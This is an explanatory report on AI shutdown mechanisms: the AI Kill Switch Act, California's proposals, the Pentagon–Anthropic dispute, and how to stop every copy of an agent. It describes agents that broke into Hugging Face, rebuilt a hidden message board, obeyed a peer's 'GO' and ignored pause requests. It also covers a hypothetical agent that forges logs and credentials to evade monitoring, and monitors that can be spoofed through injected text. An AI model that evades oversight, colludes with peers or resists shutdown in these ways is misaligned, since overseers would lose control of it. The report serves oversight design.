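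The deployer, such as an airline with a booking assistant, knows best what a halt would interrupt. Its staff know whether a storm has stranded thousands of passengers who need the assistant. But the airline can stop only its own copy, and it may have nobody who can tell a dangerous model from an ordinary bug. Some deployers also misuse the model. A criminal who rents one to run scams won't use a stop key, so the developer has to be able to cut off his access.

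A government has no revenue at stake and may know about attacks that companies can't see. It is also responsible for people who have no contract with the developer, such as people hacked by an AI agent. But a government with shutdown power might halt a model to punish a company that criticised it. Officials also usually know less about a model than its developer does, so they may stop more than they meant to.

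Something like that happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. A genuine order therefore led to a broader shutdown than it required.

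Anthropic has proposed that California be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026). A judge is independent of both the company and the officials who want the stop, and must hear evidence before ruling. This is a good check on abuse, but it works better for blocking a release planned for next month than for stopping an agent that is already breaking into a bank.

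Several parties could also hold keys jointly. Suppose the developer, the airline and a regulator each have one, and any two can stop the booking assistant. The developer and the regulator can act against a reckless airline, and the developer and the airline can act when the regulator's office is closed. The three work in different buildings, with different software and bosses, so their keys should fail together less often than those of five colleagues. But whoever notices the danger first has to convince another keyholder, and a regulator may decline to sign far more often than 10% of the time.

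The delay from joint control probably isn't worth it for the booking assistant. The airline should be able to stop its own copy alone, because it can restart the assistant in minutes if the stop was a mistake. Joint control makes more sense for a stop that reaches every customer of a model, where one bad decision could interrupt hospitals and airlines at once.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers of the largest systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to do so. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the text on Lieu's website, dated ten days earlier.

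The Secretary would act through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Before ordering a stop, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
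- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The thresholds are uneven. Unintended conduct has to kill ten people or do $100 million of damage to count under the second heading, while the fourth has no minimum harm. An agent that edits a test to make its own code pass is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The main safeguard is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so the Secretary couldn't lawfully shut down a whole model over one rigged test. But the lack of a minimum also lets the Secretary act when a system starts hiding from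 its monitors, before anyone gets hurt.

The power would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must also cost more than $100 million at market prices. CISA would update these definitions every year. Academic, personal and non-commercial services would be exempt.

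An order could require the company to stop the model from producing answers, cut off particular accounts or all users, or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check its compliance, by inspection if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so a company could wait a week without getting a reply. It would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no end date for the order, and it doesn't specify who decides when the system may restart.

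A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay the fine while it argued in court.

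The bill doesn't require the company to protect its shutdown capability from unauthorised use. A company could comply with a switch that any employee can press, or that a hacker could reach through a badly secured web page. The bill also doesn't specify how a company should check that an order comes from the Secretary. Interference with a lawful shutdown counts as a covered incident, but a forged shutdown apparently doesn't, even if it cuts off every hospital that uses the model. CISA would have to publish shutdown standards within 180 days. These could deal with forgery, but companies wouldn't have to follow them.

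The government wouldn't hold a cryptographic key under this scheme, since the company would carry out the order. That is probably wise, because a thief who broke into the Department of Homeland Security couldn't shut anything down directly, and the company's staff would have a chance to notice a fake order. The weak point is the message from the department to the company. If somebody phones the company at night claiming to be from Homeland Security, the employee who answers has to weigh a possible hoax against a possible $20 million fine.

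In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends, and his position has improved because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. As of 5 October, PolicyRisk listed ten cosponsors besides Moran, including one Republican, and no roll-call votes.

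### The sponsors' case and its critics

Lieu's best evidence is the shutdown in June. He argues that the government had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies, with no defined risk thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. Alan Rozenshtein made a similar criticism in the legal publication Lawfare. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argued that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

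The sponsors are right that a written procedure is better than an improvised one, but the bill would not clearly have prevented the trouble in June. It requires companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and none of these powers would have let Anthropic identify which users were foreign. The bill also doesn't guarantee the graduated options Lieu wants. When CISA writes its rules, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model, switch off one of its capabilities or move users to an earlier version, but may decide against it.

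Supporters make a simpler argument for the other half of the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. This seems hard to dispute, and it doesn't depend on trusting the government with emergency powers. Congress could require the capability now and decide later about the power to order a shutdown.

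Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger them, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified. Lieu's bill does fairly well on who, since it names the Secretary and two other officials to consult. But all three serve the president, so even requiring them all to agree would be a weaker check than a quorum of independent key holders. The bill requires only that the Secretary consult the other two, and neither can block an order.

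Klaassen and Frazier have a better point about what the switch would shut off. The bill covers AI systems, which it defines as both AI itself and any software or hardware that uses AI to operate autonomously, so an order to shut down "the technology" might mean one misbehaving agent or the model behind thousands of products. The definition of loss of control also leaves the Secretary a great deal of discretion over when to order a shutdown.

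The bill may also not cover the incident that prompted it. In July an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed that the agent ran on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, and that the break-in began during an internal test of the models' hacking skills. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Secretary might answer that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that an agent inside another company's servers is no longer in one. But the exclusion also mentions "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on that. Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reports an August interview in which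 Lieu cited unauthorised hacks by advanced models as the reason for urgency, so the gap is worth closing.

### California's plan

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight. *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options* (Ruskin, 2026) reports that the order also called for a panel of experts. The order sped up two new laws on independent auditing of AI systems and told the panel to explore how companies and the state could make sure that dangerous models can be shut down, but it gave no official the power to stop a model. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the ideas under study included placing independent inspectors inside AI companies and requiring each company to build an emergency shutoff.

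This was something of a change for Newsom. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would also have required developers of the largest models to implement shutdown capabilities, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations, released on 18 November, that companies should develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to act. The developer would therefore be expected to use its own key first. That order makes sense because the developer can act faster and more precisely, and the state needs to step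 in only when the developer's interests keep it from acting.

The published list of recommendations is much vaguer than Lieu's bill. It doesn't name the official who would order a shutdown, define an emergency, describe a court's role, or address protecting the switch from people who shouldn't use it. Klaassen and Frazier's objections fit the list better than the federal bill, even though they published them a month before the list appeared.

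California would go further on two practical points, though. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, whereas Lieu's federal bill requires them to maintain that capability but doesn't explicitly require them to test it. Testing is one of the main demands in Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, along with a statement of what evidence justifies a stop and who may act on it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) likewise criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. California would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Lieu's bill allows 15 days, even though the Secretary can't order a stop over an incident that nobody has reported.

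None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

If both plans passed, a developer could receive a stop order from either Washington or Sacramento. With two key holders who could each act alone, both rightful and wrongful stops would be more likely. One government might also lift its order while the other kept the model off. Congress could settle this by overriding state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would bar states from adding obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors now proposes to keep state laws that protect people more. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum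 that states can exceed.

### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's power

Both plans assume the developer should be able to stop its own models. The US Department of Defense has argued in court that this kind of control can itself be dangerous.

The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By then Claude was part of military operations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the armed forces had used it to help plan the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and were using it in the bombing campaign against Iran, where one stated use was identifying targets.

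Those uses explain why the government worried about the vendor. If a company can switch off a model that helps choose targets, it has some say over the operation, even if it never does so. A commander cannot know in advance which mission the company might object to. The same concern applies to changes that leave the model running, such as an update that makes it refuse certain requests.

Anthropic's supporters answer that it was setting terms for its own work. The Philadelphia Inquirer argued that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was trying to force a company to do work that it had never agreed to and that might violate Americans' constitutional rights. A critic quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* objected that the designation is meant for companies controlled by foreign adversaries, such as Huawei, and warned that anyone who does business with the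 government would face the same threat.

The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two rulings concern different questions, since a government can be reasonably worried about a vendor's power and still punish the vendor for what it said. The speech ruling doesn't establish that Anthropic's control was harmless, nor does the September ruling establish that Anthropic would have misused it. How much control a vendor has depends largely on where the model runs. Anthropic can cut off service immediately if the military reaches Claude through Anthropic's servers, but it may be able to do little more than withhold the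 next version if the military runs a copy on its own isolated network.

The designation is also an odd remedy for this risk, because it pushes the military towards other suppliers, and any supplier that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off too. Lieu's bill would require the largest of these suppliers to keep that ability. The bill's exemptions don't mention the armed forces, so a company could be legally required to maintain a switch that the Pentagon regards as a reason not to buy from it.

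The military could avoid the problem by running the model itself and holding the only stop keys. If Anthropic then discovered that a version of Claude was misidentifying targets, it could warn the Pentagon but not stop the model. Requiring both sides to sign a stop command would prevent either from halting the model alone, which addresses the commander's worry about a sudden cut-off. But it would let either side keep a faulty system running by refusing to sign, and parties suing each other can't be expected to agree quickly.

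## Making the stop reach every running copy, and testing it

After the key holders sign a stop command and the verifier accepts it, the system still has to stop. This is easy if the agent is one program on one machine, but Axios points out that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them. DW explains that a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act would mean disabling or slowing several technical processes.

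Suppose the online shop has grown, and its pricing agent now runs as 200 copies across three data centres. All the copies start marking items down to a penny. The engineer signs command 43, an instruction for every copy to stop.

### From the signature to the last copy

The verifier first needs a list of the copies to stop. If the list is an hour old and the shop has started 12 copies since then, those 12 keep cutting prices. The shop can avoid this by blocking new copies before it stops the old ones.

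Next, the command has to reach each copy and work. Suppose there are 200 copies, and each has a 99.5% chance of stopping, independently of the others. The chance that they all stop is 0.995^200, or about 37%, and on average one copy keeps running. If each copy's chance of stopping is 99.99%, the chance that they all stop rises to about 98%. The engineer therefore needs a report of which copies have stopped, so that she can stop the rest. Permission that expires would eventually stop a copy that the command missed.

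The copies may also have created sub-agents, which NVIDIA describes as each specialising in one task. If the copy that prices garden furniture has a sub-agent that matches competitors' discounts, ending the parent may leave the sub-agent running with the passwords its parent gave it. Cancelling the sub-agent's passwords should stop the discounts, but only if the shop knows about all of them. Colgan and colleagues at Brown University note that agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

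An agent can also leave programs running on someone else's machines. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One agent complained to the others that a peer's programs were still sending output from those servers every few minutes, and that the peer had ignored requests to pause. Stopping the agents on OpenAI's computers would not by itself have removed the programs they had left on Hugging Face's. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which should prevent new copies, but Hugging Face could not clean up its own servers until it knew about the break-in.

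Some copies may be entirely outside the developer's control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites an October warning from Anthropic's researchers that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Legal orders may also miss some copies. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since August, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market. Such an order could end the service in Paris while the same model kept running in Texas.

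### Why not cut the power?

Colgan and colleagues rank the ways to stop an out-of-control AI and put cutting the power last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Action | Who takes it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches carefully enough |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials that no human knows about |
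| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data centre | The centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, among others | Any missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

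Several of these steps could fail together, because a capable system might deceive the people who would otherwise order the stop.

The researchers think a power cut would be most useful when a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that people can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The licence gives the developer no way to stop the adapted agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself and sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

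This range of cases may be quite narrow. An agent that has broken into hundreds of organisations can look for somewhere else to run in each of them. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug probably won't work if the agent can re-establish itself faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. But a large model needs powerful hardware, which most hospitals don't have, so some agents may have difficulty moving.

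The study identifies five failure modes for an order to cut the power, including on-site backup generators and batteries, several legal and institutional uncertainties, and the difficulty of finding the agent. The agent is hard to find partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous model are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it.

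US officials have no quick, lawful way to disconnect a data centre. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere first. Colgan and colleagues still consider the courts the realistic route when companies won't act voluntarily, and call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop."

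Backup power is a more basic obstacle. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. On 10 July 2024, a piece of protective equipment failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, the world's busiest data-centre market, and caused a series of disturbances, each lasting milliseconds. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*, these were enough to make 60 data centres switch to backup power automatically. The National Laboratory of the Rockies explains that many data centres switch after three voltage drops within a minute, and stay on backup until somebody resets the equipment by hand.

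Data centres ran on backup power for several days after a fire at a Virginia substation in the summer of 2025, according to state officials cited in Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*. The government could order the operator to turn off the generators too, but an operator willing to do that could have turned off the servers instead, without any need to cut the power. Disconnecting the grid is therefore least effective against an operator who refuses to cooperate, which is the situation it is meant for.

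Officials who didn't know which building held the agent might be tempted to disconnect a whole cluster of data centres, which could endanger everyone else's electricity. When a lot of demand for power disappears at once, grid operators have to reduce supply quickly to avoid damaging power plants. WSJ's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) reports an estimate by the Texas grid operator that suddenly losing more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand would put its system at risk of failure.

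### When a monitor orders the stop

A court order is far too slow to stop an agent that can break into a server in an afternoon. Even people inside a company can be slow to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June. Agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 22 days after the alert.

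OpenAI wants software to order some of the stops that now depend on its staff, who have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. It describes its end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and on 2 September it told House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were building the capability.

Speed is a good reason to automate. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so even the 30-minute rule would have left plenty of time. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used its investigation of the incident to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behavior, and the next incident might look different. Thirty minutes could also be too long, since one of the agents in July gave another a six-minute deadline.

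A monitor is neither a person nor an organization, so when one stops an agent by itself, the most sensible choice of principal is whoever had the authority to approve the rule it applies. That person or committee decided in advance that certain alarms justify a stop, and should be accountable for the false ones. Responsibility is currently split at OpenAI because the company set the rule, but staff can overrule an alarm and someone has to be awake to carry out the pause.

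Removing the staff would also remove a check on spoofing. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's written reasoning, and in July messages from other agents influenced that reasoning. So an outsider who can get an agent to read their text might set off the alarm without any key, much as malware authors set off the guardrail in Cohen's tests. A person investigating the alarm may realise it was spoofed. A fully automatic stop would need some other protection, such as limiting the monitor to brief pauses, which do little damage if mistaken. OpenAI plans "tiered responses", which could work this way.

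The agents obeyed instructions to stop and start from peers that had no authority to give them. When one agent posted a request to hold while it prepared to copy data, others waited for its permission to continue. Another agent paused because it recognised that the task didn't authorise harm to Hugging Face's systems, but it went ahead after a peer wrote "GO" on their shared message board, which it treated as authorisation. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help, but a signed permission would be much harder for an attacker to forge than a "GO" message.

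### Quarantine from a separate chip

NVIDIA's (2026) reference design, the Open Agent Safety Platform, puts part of the stop mechanism on separate hardware. A program called OpenShell runs the agent on the server's main processor inside a sandbox, an isolated space that limits what the agent can reach. Another program, Sentry, runs on a separate processor, which in NVIDIA's newest systems sits on the server's only path to the AI model. According to Blycha and colleagues, who cite NVIDIA's launch announcement, the platform can quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox.

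This largely keeps the verifier out of the model's reach. An agent that took over the main processor would still have to get past Sentry to use its model. The trigger is also harder to abuse than one that reacts to words, because it depends on what the agent tries to do. A stranger could get an agent quarantined by persuading it to attempt an escape, but an agent that attempts to escape should probably be stopped anyway.

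The quarantine reaches only machines with the hardware, so it wouldn't affect a copy on an ordinary rented server. Nvidia also says that AI labs, businesses and hardware providers share responsibility, which leaves open who may release a quarantined agent. Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that the rules a business writes for its own agents can limit what those agents reach but don't settle whose authority they act under.

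Nvidia's security chief objected in 2025 to kill switches that take control away from a chip's owner. The new platform seems consistent with that objection as long as the owner decides whether to use it and writes its rules. But it would then do nothing to stop an owner who wants to keep a dangerous agent running.

### What an assessor can ask for

An assessor should first ask when the company last stopped the system on purpose. A dated drill is the most direct evidence that somebody has planned how to carry out a stop, the step that Colgan and colleagues say current proposals neglect. The record should show who gave the order, what it covered and which copies and sub-agents stopped. A drill on one test server proves little about 200 copies in three data centres. Outside testers also help. Axios reports that the research group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system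 and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The drill should measure the time to halt, from the first alarm to the last action of the slowest copy. An average would hide a single copy that ran all night. Timing the alarm, the decision and the halt separately is also useful, because stopping a server in a second gains almost nothing if the company takes three weeks to act on an alert. The timeline in OpenAI's summary records when the company began stopping the July test runs but not when the last one ended.

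Next, the assessor should ask to see the drill's log and check that it distinguishes a deliberate stop from a crash. TomWikiAssist's operator spent twelve hours looking for the cause of sessions that had ended without an error message. For each stop, the log should show which command or alarm caused it, who sent it and which copies confirmed it. The agent must not be able to edit the log, or it could send its owner false records, as the agent in the Brown scenario does.

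The assessor also needs the right to see the logs after a real incident. OpenAI did not give Casar and Matsui the logs from July when they asked about the break-in. Some of the details may still come out in court, because California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

A drill should include commands that the verifier ought to reject. The company could send a stop with no valid signature, an old stop that the verifier has already accepted, and one signed by somebody who has left the company. The verifier should reject and record all of them, then act on a genuine command immediately. The Texas dealership would have failed this test, because its website accepted a colleague's password from a man it had fired. The drill should also test permission to start or continue, given what the agents did when they read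 "GO".

Finally, the assessor should ask who may restart the system and what they must know first. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an investigation, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the affected service. The company then resumed its tests without understanding that agents had been using the service to communicate and to reach the internet. An internal team had seen signs of both in late May, but the people in charge of the response didn't know how significant those signs were. By 8 July, the agents had rebuilt their message board and were back on the internet.

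OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A good rule would have someone outside the team whose deadline depends on the restart approve it, require a written explanation of what went wrong, and allow for a partial restart. In late August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
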